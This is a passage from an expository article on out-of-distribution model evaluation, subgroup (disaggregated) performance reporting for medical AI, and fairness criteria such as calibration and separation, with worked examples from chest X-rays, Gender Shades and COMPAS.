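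The medical results were more relevant to practice but were based on fewer cases. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, which again differed only in a random seed, varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set of 3,712 images. The smaller sample did not easily explain this (p = 0.007). Ten networks that classify skin conditions showed some evidence of extra variation in one of the four skin types examined (p = 0.03), and chance could explain the variation in the other three. The researchers also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that used different but closely related genetic variants. The predictors did about equally well on British participants in a large health study. Their ranking on these participants had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on non-British participants.

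These findings are compatible with accuracy on the line. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, a range over which general skill matters more than anything else. For two networks at 75.8% and 76.0%, the line predicts a difference of about 0.2 points in the new setting, so any larger difference must have another cause. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes a similar change on a different task, recognising inputs unlike the training data. More accurate image classifiers tended to be better at this up to an accuracy of about 76% (a rank correlation of 0.38), but above that level the relationship vanished (−0.08), a change concealed by a single correlation across all the models.

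### How OODSelect searches for reversals

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argued that accuracy on the line results from flawed benchmarks. Many researchers had taken it as a sign that spurious correlations rarely do much harm. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not everywhere, such as the link between severe illness and a mark that one hospital puts on the X-rays of its sickest patients. A benchmark can measure the harm from such a link only if the link breaks in its outside data, and in that case higher held-out accuracy should not match up so closely with higher outside accuracy.

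In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce OODSelect, a method that searches the out-of-distribution data in existing benchmarks for a subset on which models with higher held-out accuracy tend to do worse. Unlike algorithms that search for the slices where a single model fails, OODSelect compares hundreds or thousands of models at once.

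The researchers first train N models on data from the familiar settings and record each model's held-out accuracy. They then run every model on all d outside examples and enter the results in a matrix Z with one row per model and one column per example. The entry Z_ij is 1 if model i is right on example j, and 0 otherwise. A list of numbers s marks which examples belong to the subset, with s_j = 1 for those included and 0 for the rest. The accuracy of model i on the subset is

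a_i(s) = Σ_j Z_ij s_j / Σ_j s_j

Next, they apply the probit transform to both sets of accuracies and calculate the correlation r(s) between them across the models. They aim to find the subset of a given size S with the lowest r(s).

There are far too many possible subsets to check. The researchers therefore let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, which allows a computer to improve the list in small steps, and minimise

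r(s) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)²

The second term is a penalty that keeps the subset close to the intended size. This search finds good subsets but not necessarily the best ones.

A search this flexible could exploit accidental errors of particular models, so Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models at random. They used 60% to find the subset and 20% to choose between versions of the search, and calculated the final correlation on the remaining 20%.

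### The results

The most striking result came from 1,800 models trained to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four public collections and tested on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the test images, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images (77%), it was −0.60, though the paper's full list of results gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size. The correlation was close to zero (−0.02) for subsets of 60,000 images and positive again (+0.46) for 65,000.

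The full list also includes rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models and are less sensitive to a few extreme ones:

| Outside data | Correlation on all examples | Examples selected | Correlation on selection | Rank correlation on selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
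| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

In Terra Incognita, the outside images come from a camera at a new location. A smaller selection of 1,000 images had a correlation of −0.77. In the paper's examples, the selected images show bobcats half hidden or in infrared, while the images left out show them centred and in daylight, much like the training data.

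Salaudeen and colleagues write that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. That is true of the X-rays, the comments and the wildlife images, but not of PACS or hospital 5. In both of those selections, models that were more accurate on familiar data still tended to rank higher on the new data, so a few unusual models may have produced the negative correlations. The PACS selection was also only 6% of the data. In one version of the abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "is often an artifact" of pooling different examples. In the conference proceedings version, they write that it "can be" one, which the results support better.

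### What the comparisons rule out

OODSelect searches for reversals, so finding some is weak evidence on its own. The researchers compared its selections with random examples and with those that models most often got wrong. For the X-rays, 55,000 random images gave a correlation of 0.84, so reducing the number of images does not cause the reversal. For the most-misclassified images, the correlation was near zero in small sets, −0.44 at its lowest, and 0.84 at 55,000 images, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal either. The researchers used separate models to calculate the final figure, which makes accidental errors an unlikely cause, although models with similar designs may share errors. When the two groups of models came from different design families, the X-ray reversal weakened but did not disappear.

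However, neither comparison set was found by a search. A stricter test would run OODSelect on artificial data with no spurious correlation and see how large a reversed subset it finds. The poor result on PACS is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't always produce a large reversal.

The comparisons also don't establish the cause. The fifth X-ray collection may label certain cases differently from the other four, as the researchers say that annotation guidelines vary between collections. If it labels a borderline condition as normal and the others label it as abnormal, the models that learned the task best will get the most of these cases "wrong". Comparing the selection with the hardest images helps to rule out label errors spread evenly over the data, but not a systematic difference of this kind. Results from vision-language models, which can classify images without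 training on the task, count against this explanation. Those that did better on the familiar X-rays also did better on the selected ones (a correlation of 0.94), whereas opposite labels should have produced a reversal here too. But these models may have seen the public collections during training, so having radiologists re-read a sample of the selected images would be a better check.

The share of X-rays with no abnormal finding was about the same in the selection (39%) as in the full set of outside X-rays (38%). This makes a simpler explanation unlikely, namely that the more accurate models call more patients healthy and the selection consists mostly of sick ones. The researchers have weaker evidence about which patients are affected. They write that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and support this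 by reporting that one category of these conditions was more common in the selection (68%) than in the full set (61%). That shows who is in the selection, but to show that better models do worse on these patients, they would need to calculate the correlation for patients with pleural conditions alone.

### What a reversal means for individual patients

The university's account of the research makes stronger claims than the paper. In the MIT News article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, the paper's senior researcher, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Jarvis also writes that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

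The two percentages match the paper's figures for the sizes of the largest selections with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The 6% is the PACS selection, on which better models still tended to rank higher, and the 75% is the X-ray selection. Even at the stronger correlation of −0.60, accuracy on familiar data accounts for only 36% (the square of the correlation) of the variation between models on the selected images. The best model on familiar data could therefore easily rank in the middle on the selection. A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the better models lose, which could be a fraction of a percentage point.

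Even a model that really is the worst on a selection need not be worse for most of the patients in it. Suppose a hospital tests two models, a weaker and a stronger one, on 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Number | Weaker model right | Stronger model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, with a rare condition | 200 | 160 | 100 |
| Selected, others | 570 | 400 | 430 |
| All selected | 770 | 560 | 530 |
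| Not selected | 230 | 130 | 200 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 690 | 730 |

The stronger model is better overall but worse on the selected 77%. The whole loss comes from 200 of the selected patients, and the model is better on the other 570. A search for the largest selection tends to produce this pattern because it can keep adding patients for whom the stronger model is slightly better until they cancel out the loss. The average over the selection then hides differences between patients, just as the average over everyone does.

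The paper does show that, in several benchmarks, models' scores on the original data have a strong positive correlation with their scores on the outside data as a whole. But on large groups of examples within the outside data, the ranking of models tends to reverse. A buyer can't rule out such a group from average scores, even if those scores come from a new setting.

### Choosing a model for a new setting

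Testing the candidates in one additional setting helps, but success there may not predict success in the next. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) evaluated language models on several outside test sets for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. After controlling for ordinary held-out performance, it found that results on two outside sets could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another.

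The most direct solution is for the hospital to test the candidate models on its own patients. If those patients are a random sample of the ones it will treat, Hoeffding's inequality applies again. For example, the hospital might compare two models on 1,000 local cases and find that exactly one model is right in 10% of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about one percentage point, which is small enough to detect a difference of two or three points.

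Such a sample is much less useful for rare kinds of patient. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting image classifiers that rely on spurious correlations. The researchers chose each method's settings using validation data, and the corrected models' validation scores considerably overestimated their test performance. In one task based on celebrity photographs, the validation data also favoured the wrong setting. The researchers warn that when a group has only two validation examples, a long search may turn up a model that gets both right by luck.

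## Measuring performance for each subgroup

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients can report results for each subgroup as well as for all patients. The arithmetic of this disaggregated evaluation is easy, but deciding what to compare and finding enough cases in each group are harder.

### Choosing the groups, the metric and the reference

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the decisions involved in measuring performance separately for each group, including who runs the evaluation. Developers know their system and can test its parts before release, but they often keep the results to themselves. Outside researchers and journalists are more credible and may think of groups that the developers overlooked, but they can usually observe only the system's outputs. The evaluators also have to decide whether they are exploring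 or testing a hypothesis. Confirming a disparity requires a hypothesis stated in advance, enough data on every group, and a way to account for everything else that affects performance. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory.

Evaluators can define subgroups by social categories such as race and gender, or by visible properties such as skin tone and glasses. Social categories matter because so much disadvantage is tied to them, but official records may differ from how people describe themselves. Visible properties partly avoid this problem, but results for them support fewer conclusions about race or gender. The dataset often limits the choice. A hospital that records age and sex but not first language can't check whether its model fails patients who speak another language at home.

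The choice of metric can change which group seems worse off. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Their results for three groups were:

| Patients | Images | Accuracy | Recall | Healthy hearts correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
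| White | 12,635 | 87% | 43% | 94% |
| Black | 1,164 | 83% | 60% | 89% |
| Asian | 2,418 | 86% | 48% | 93% |

The model had its lowest accuracy and highest recall on Black patients. It missed a smaller share of enlarged hearts in this group than in the others but raised more false alarms, so whether it performed worse for Black patients depends on which error does more harm.

Evaluators can report a gap as a difference or as a ratio. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a system wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The difference is nine percentage points, but the rate for non-binary people is ten times as high. If the evaluators reported acceptance rates instead (99% and 90%), the ratio would be 1.1.

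They also need a reference, such as the best-performing group, everyone outside the group, or the overall average. The overall average makes gaps look smaller because it includes the group itself. If a group makes up a share w of the cases, then

a_group − a_overall = (1 − w) · (a_group − a_others)

A group that makes up half the patients and does 10 points worse than the other half is only 5 points below the average.

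### Gender Shades

The best-known disaggregated evaluation, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that predict a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru examined skin type partly because default camera settings suit lighter skin better. Existing test sets were little help. One US government benchmark of 500 people included only 22 darker-skinned women (4.4%).

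The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had high shares of women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance. The error rates were:

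| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru label these figures as one minus precision, but judging by the group sizes and totals, they appear to be the share of each group that the software misclassified. Darker women made up 21% of the faces but 61 to 72% of the errors. With about 270 darker women, the margin of error is five or six points, so chance can't explain the gaps. To check whether poor photographs caused the errors, the researchers looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and pose. In those portraits, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker women and nobody else.

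All three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested these versions on the same faces and found that error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. The contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the improvement, though the companies knew which faces to expect, and new portraits would have been a stricter test. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew gender classification from general use. Its announcement, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, cited the risk of misuse, including stereotyping and discrimination, and did not mention the study.

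*Gender Shades* is good evidence against the selection reading, the view that data alone determine what to test. The researchers had to suspect a problem, add an attribute that the existing data lacked, and find people whom those data left out before any data could show the failure.

### Failures at the intersection of two attributes

Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, so a breakdown by either attribute alone would have greatly understated the 20.8% for darker women. In the extreme case, single-attribute breakdowns show nothing at all. Suppose a model has these accuracies in four groups of equal size:

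| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Men | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Both sexes | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The model is equally accurate for women and men, and for younger and older patients, yet it makes wrong predictions for a quarter of older women and a quarter of younger men. Differences in accuracy are unlikely to cancel out exactly in practice, but they will partly cancel out if a model does badly on one subgroup, such as older women, and better on the subgroups that share its sex or age.

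### How many cases each group needs

Crossing attributes solves this problem but quickly leaves too few cases in each cell. For a group with true accuracy p, the number of cases needed to estimate it to within t at 95% confidence is approximately

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / t²

Measuring an accuracy near 90% with a margin of 3 points takes about 384 test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case, would require about 2,050. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups give 60 cells. If 10,000 test cases are spread evenly, each cell gets about 167, and the margin is about 4.5 points. To reach 384 in every cell, the hospital would need about 23,000 cases.

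Real subgroups are rarely that even. By the same formula, a subgroup with 20 cases has a margin of about 13 points. If the model is right on 18 of the 20, the more reliable exact calculation gives a range of 68% to 99%. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 5,000 patients with diabetes. The sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, but only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic groups gave 32 subgroups, and nearly half of them had fewer than 25 patients.

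Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one, and comparing their recall takes even more, because recall is calculated only from patients who had the outcome. If the recall of the hospital's model is 70% in one group and 65% in another, the hospital needs about 1,370 returning patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one patient in ten returns, that means about 13,700 patients per group.

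Published audits have much smaller samples than this. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a five-point gap takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of its 78 subgroup cells was that large. The median cell had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. In simulations with 500 patients per group, a real five-point gap was detected only 9% of the time. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports a similar shortage when comparing two clinical models within each subgroup, with enough cases in only 57 of 156 subgroups.

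Small groups also need different statistics. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for subgroup analysis, uses a different method to compute confidence intervals for AUROC when a group has 50 or fewer cases, because the usual intervals miss the true value far too often in groups that small. Testing many groups also produces false positives. With 60 cells, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about three even if the model were equally good in all of them, and the number of false positives grows when an algorithm searches through thousands of slices.

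### Borrowing strength from other groups

Evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which conceals the people whom the breakdown was meant to reveal. An alternative is to estimate a small group's accuracy partly from the results of other groups. Let y be the measured accuracy in a group of n cases, m the average accuracy across groups, σ² the variance of a single result and τ² the variance of true accuracy between groups. A simple version of this estimate is

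m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)] · (y − m)

Suppose m is 90%, σ² is 0.09, and true accuracies differ between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points. A group of 20 with a measured accuracy of 70% gets an estimate of 83%, because a low score in such a small sample could easily be due to chance. A group of 400 with the same measurement gets 72%. Over many groups of 20, the method reduces the typical error from 6.7 points to 4.0. But if the model's true accuracy in one of these groups is 70%, the estimate will average 83%, so the method does worst for the groups that differ most from the others.

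**Structured regression.** Herlihy and colleagues improve on this by predicting a different value for each group. They first compute the ordinary estimate Z_a for each group a, with variance σ²/n_a. Then they describe the group by a list of features φ_a: its race, its age band, its sex, the exact combination of the three, and possible innocent explanations such as how often its members had been in hospital. A computer then chooses coefficients θ to minimise

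Σ_a (n_a/σ²) · (θ_0 + θ·φ_a − Z_a)² + λ Σ_j |θ_j|

The fitted value θ_0 + θ·φ_a is the new estimate for group a. The weight n_a makes large groups count for more, and λ sets the penalty on large coefficients. When λ is zero, each group keeps its ordinary estimate, because the feature for its exact combination can account for any difference. When λ is very large, all groups get the same average. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to most of the data and checks it on the rest.

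Herlihy and colleagues treated the results from about 74,000 hospital admissions as the true values, drew samples of 5,000 and measured how far each method's estimates were from those values. Structured regression was much more accurate than the ordinary method, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older formulas of the simple kind described above had similar accuracy, but the researchers knew of no standard way to compute confidence intervals for them.

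Regression can also help show whether a failure is specific to an intersection. For five speech recognition systems and 4,282 audio clips, the researchers compared a regression model with only separate effects of race and gender to one that added a combined effect. When they treated the clips as independent, the data supported a combined effect (p < 0.001). But the clips came from only 105 speakers, and when the researchers first averaged the results for each speaker, the data supported only the separate effects. They note that this does not rule out a combined effect.

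**SureMap.** Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, start from the same ordinary estimates but assume that each group's true error rate is a sum of random effects. With two attributes,

μ_g = τ_0 ζ_0 + τ_sex ζ_sex + τ_age ζ_age + τ_both ζ_g

Each ζ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. All groups share ζ_0, groups of the same sex share ζ_sex, groups of the same age share ζ_age, and each group has its own ζ_g. The τ values set how large these effects tend to be. Because of the shared age effect, results for older men help to estimate the error rate for older women. Given the τ values, the method computes the most probable error rate μ̂_g for each group, and relies more on a group's own result y_g when the group is large.

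To choose the τ values without splitting scarce data, Khodak and colleagues use Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the error of the μ̂_g without knowing the truth. For d groups it equals

(1/d) Σ n_g (μ̂_g − y_g)² + (2σ²/d) Σ ∂μ̂_g/∂y_g − σ²

The first sum grows as the estimates move away from the measured results, and the second grows as the estimates follow random noise in those results more closely. The best τ values balance the two sums.

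SureMap can also use results from other customers of the same model. In a test with census data from 50 US states and territories, this roughly halved the typical error compared with the ordinary method and improved the estimates in all but two. On 20 sets of speech recordings, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Data from even one other customer helped. However, the reference values excluded groups with fewer than 40 cases in the full data, so these gains may not extend to the rarest groups.

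Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased towards "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is. Most of SureMap's gain came from using the overall average and the effects of single attributes. In the example of the four equal groups, these would give an estimate of 85% for every group, so if there were few older women, SureMap would tend to move their 75% towards 85%. Both methods are therefore better at estimating ordinary small groups than at finding unusual ones. An evaluator who uses them should report the raw result and the number of cases beside each adjusted estimate.

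### What medical device makers report

These methods require at least a count and a result for each group, and the published evidence on medical devices seldom includes both. According to Barocas and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinical trial results by race, gender and age, but much less information is public for AI devices. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 devices on the agency's list up to August 2024. They found reports of a clinical performance study for only 505 devices, of which 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups.

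Some subgroup figures describe only who took part in the test. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found data on patients' sex in 43.5% of the public summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024, and data on race or ethnicity in 15.5%. A buyer can learn from such data whether the test included Black patients, but not how well the device worked for them. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product in Japan with published performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

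Journal articles supply only some of the missing subgroup results. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 studies (14%) reported both the number of patients and the performance for any group defined by sex, age or race, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Neither newer studies nor studies without manufacturer funding were significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

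Walston and colleagues also calculate how badly a group could fare without anyone noticing. If overall recall is S and the group makes up a share x of the patients with the disease, its recall could be as low as

1 − (1 − S)/x

which assumes that every missed case belongs to that group. One chest X-ray product had an average recall of 84%. With women making up 47% of the patients, their recall could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14%, it could be zero. These are limits and not estimates, but a buyer who sees only the average can't rule them out.

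Estimating a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points for each sex requires about 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. If one in ten patients has the disease, the dataset needs about 1,400 patients of each sex. By similar calculations, 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small to compare men and women, the two largest subgroups. Combining studies later will not always solve this problem.

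### Limits on collecting group data

Reporting results by subgroup requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and evaluators may have good reasons for not knowing. The photographer usually licenses a photograph, and the person in it may never have agreed to its use in a test. An Illinois law on biometric data has led to extensive litigation over how companies collect and use such data. Evaluators who lack group labels can have strangers or software guess them, but the guesses may be wrong, and people may object to being assigned a race or gender. Some people do not want any evaluation, because a dataset that records their group could be used against them.

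Protecting the data also makes tests harder to repeat. Buolamwini and Gebru limited the use of their portraits to non-commercial research, so a company that wants to check its own product has to build a similar set, which can't be identical. Medical records raise the same conflict between privacy and repeatability, especially for small subgroups, because a table of results for six Hispanic women over 80 might reveal something about one of them.

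*A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) proposes choosing the evaluation with the highest expected value of information gained, minus ethical harm and cost. Privacy is one of the harms. Under this formula, a more informative test is not always better, though the paper offers no way to put numbers on these quantities. Recruiting volunteers with consent and payment avoids many of the problems, but it is expensive and places the most burden on groups that are already disadvantaged, since a rare group has few members to share the work. Sharing summaries can reduce the need for new data. SureMap, for instance, needs only each group's average result, its number of cases and an estimate of the variance, so hospitals that use the same model could combine their evidence without exchanging patient records.

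## What a performance gap between subgroups does and does not show

With enough patients in each subgroup, a hospital can establish that its model performs worse for one of them, but it still has to work out why. Evaluators often blame the model or its training data. For instance, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) attributes unequal performance to sparse data, skewed datasets or modelling decisions. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when the groups themselves differ, even the best possible model, built on unlimited and representative data, will usually perform unequally. They also argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness.

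### Why the best possible model can show a gap

Suppose a hospital's records distinguish two kinds of patient. Clear patients have a 5% risk of returning within 30 days and ambiguous patients have a 40% risk, wherever they live. In the north of the city 80% of patients are clear, and in the south 40% are.

The Bayes-optimal predictor gives each patient the true probability of the outcome given the available inputs:

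f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Here it returns 5% or 40%. Both are below 50%, so the most accurate yes-or-no rule predicts "no return" for everyone. That rule is right for 95% of clear patients and 60% of ambiguous ones, which leads to these accuracies:

North: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

South: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%

No other rule using these records could do better in either area. If we reweight the northern patients so that 40% are clear, as in the south, accuracy in the north also becomes 74% and the gap disappears.

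Equal scores can be just as misleading. Suppose a faulty model also predicted a return for a random 19% of the clear patients in the north. Accuracy would then be about 74% in both areas, so a disaggregated evaluation would show no gap, even though the northern patients' records allow much better predictions.

### Calibration, sufficiency and separation

Accuracy is only one way to compare groups. Three other criteria concern the risk score R that a model gives each person:

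- **Calibration** requires the outcome to occur as often as the score indicates. Of the patients with a score of 40%, 40% should return.
- **Sufficiency** requires people with the same score to have the outcome equally often in every group, even if the score itself is too high or too low. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | R, A) = P(Y = 1 | R), where A is the group.
- **Separation** requires people with the same outcome to have the same distribution of scores in every group, or P(R | Y, A) = P(R | Y). Recall is then equal across groups, and so is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags.

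The scores of 5% and 40% are calibrated and satisfy sufficiency, but they violate separation. Suppose the hospital flags every patient whose risk is above 20%, which means all the ambiguous ones:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who return | 12% | 26% |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| Recall | 67% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 49% |

Flagged patients are equally likely to return in both areas, but among patients who will not return, those in the southern area are more than three times as likely to be flagged as those in the other area.

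The same conflict lay behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, recounts how journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings had equal precision for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings followed from a single identity. If p is the share of a group with the outcome (its base rate), then

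false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − precision) / precision] · recall

In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differ, a model with equal precision for the two groups cannot also have both equal recall and equal false positive rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. Suppose that people with the outcome have the same average score x in both groups, and that people without it have the same average score z. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p·x + (1 − p)·z. Rearranging gives

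p / (1 − p) = z / (1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect, where x is 1 and z is 0.

Ordinary training tends to favour calibration and sufficiency over separation. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) compares a model's expected loss with that of the best predictor that can use each person's group. For squared loss, the average violation of either calibration or sufficiency is at most four times the square root of the difference between the two losses. A difference of 0.0001 therefore limits the violation to 4 percentage points. But if base rates differ and the outcome is not perfectly predictable, a model must violate separation as it approaches the best predictor.

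Forcing error rates to be equal can make decisions worse. The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of a recommendation to screen every American with a diabetes risk of at least 1.5%. Among people without diabetes, this means screening 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of White Americans, because more Asian Americans are above the threshold. Equalising these rates would require different thresholds for the two groups, so some people would miss a test that others at lower risk receive.

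A developer can equalise false positive rates by discarding information. The original version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) estimated the risk of violent reoffending from the COMPAS data. The scores were about as accurate at ranking black defendants by risk as at ranking white defendants (AUROC of 0.76 and 0.75), but black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel then grouped low-risk black defendants with high-risk ones and gave everyone in a group its average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUROC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

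### Four ways in which groups can differ

The northern and southern patients differ only in their mix. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish this from three other simple differences, each of which affects performance in its own way:

| Difference between groups | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The outcome for a given record | Southern patients are older, but age carries the same risk everywhere |
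| Outcome shift | The mix of records | Records look alike, but southern patients have less help at home, which nobody records, and return more often |
| Label shift | The appearance of each condition | Pneumonia is more common in the south but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Presentation shift | The frequency of the condition | Pneumonia is equally common, but old scars hide it more often in the south |

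The first two apply when the inputs influence the outcome, as age influences readmission. The last two apply when the condition produces the inputs, as pneumonia produces shadows on an X-ray. Real groups may differ in both ways at once, which Pfohl and colleagues call a complex shift. They attribute the differences to unobserved factors distributed unequally between groups, such as social conditions that affect health, rather than to group membership itself.

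Suppose an X-ray model detects 80% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients in both the north and the south. If there is label shift, with pneumonia in half the southern patients and a tenth of the northern ones, the model's precision is 89% in the south and 47% in the north. An evaluator would find a very large gap by comparing precision but none by comparing recall.

### Comparing like with like

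Pfohl and colleagues propose adding a weighted comparison to the usual breakdown. The evaluator picks a control variable V, which can be the inputs X, the outcome Y or the score R. For each group a, the evaluator then reweights the whole population to have that group's distribution of V. If m_i is the result for person i (1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, when the metric is accuracy), the reweighted performance is

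M_a = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = P(A = a | V_i)

and the test statistic is

T_a = (average of m_i within group a) − M_a

If T_a is zero, the difference in V accounts for the difference between the group's performance and the population's. Suppose equally many patients live in each area, so overall accuracy is 81% and accuracy in the south is 74%. One in three clear patients and three in four ambiguous patients live in the south. Weighting patients by these fractions reduces the share of clear patients in the population from 60% to 40% and lowers accuracy to 74%. This matches the south's accuracy, so T_a for the south is zero. When V contains many variables, the evaluator can estimate the weights by training a second model to predict the group from V.

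The method builds on research on how models perform in new settings. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) studied cases such as an employment model whose accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. They compare two populations on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. For the two areas of the city, clear patients would make up 64% of this distribution, and accuracy on it would be 82.4% for both northern and southern patients. The 14-point gap then splits into 5.6 points for the change from the northern mix to the shared one, 8.4 points for the change from the shared mix to the southern one, and zero for any difference between similar patients. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023)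 used a related approach, resampling their test sets to study performance gaps by race and sex.

Which control variable works depends on how the groups differ and on whether the model uses group membership as an input:

| Difference between groups | Model without group membership | Best model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X (also R, for the best model) | X or R |
| Label shift | Y | R |
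| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | None of the three | R |

In the pneumonia example, controlling for Y removes the gap because the model treats all sick patients alike and all healthy patients alike. A model that also used patients' location would give northern patients lower scores for the same X-ray, since pneumonia is rarer in the north. Recall would then differ between the areas, and controlling for Y would no longer remove the gap. For the best model that uses the group, controlling for R removes the gap because the model's scores satisfy sufficiency.

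The same records can support several comparisons with different answers, so an evaluator needs some knowledge of how the data arose to interpret a performance gap between subgroups. The possibility of different answers also weakens the interpretation that selection explains the gap.

### The simulation and the census tasks

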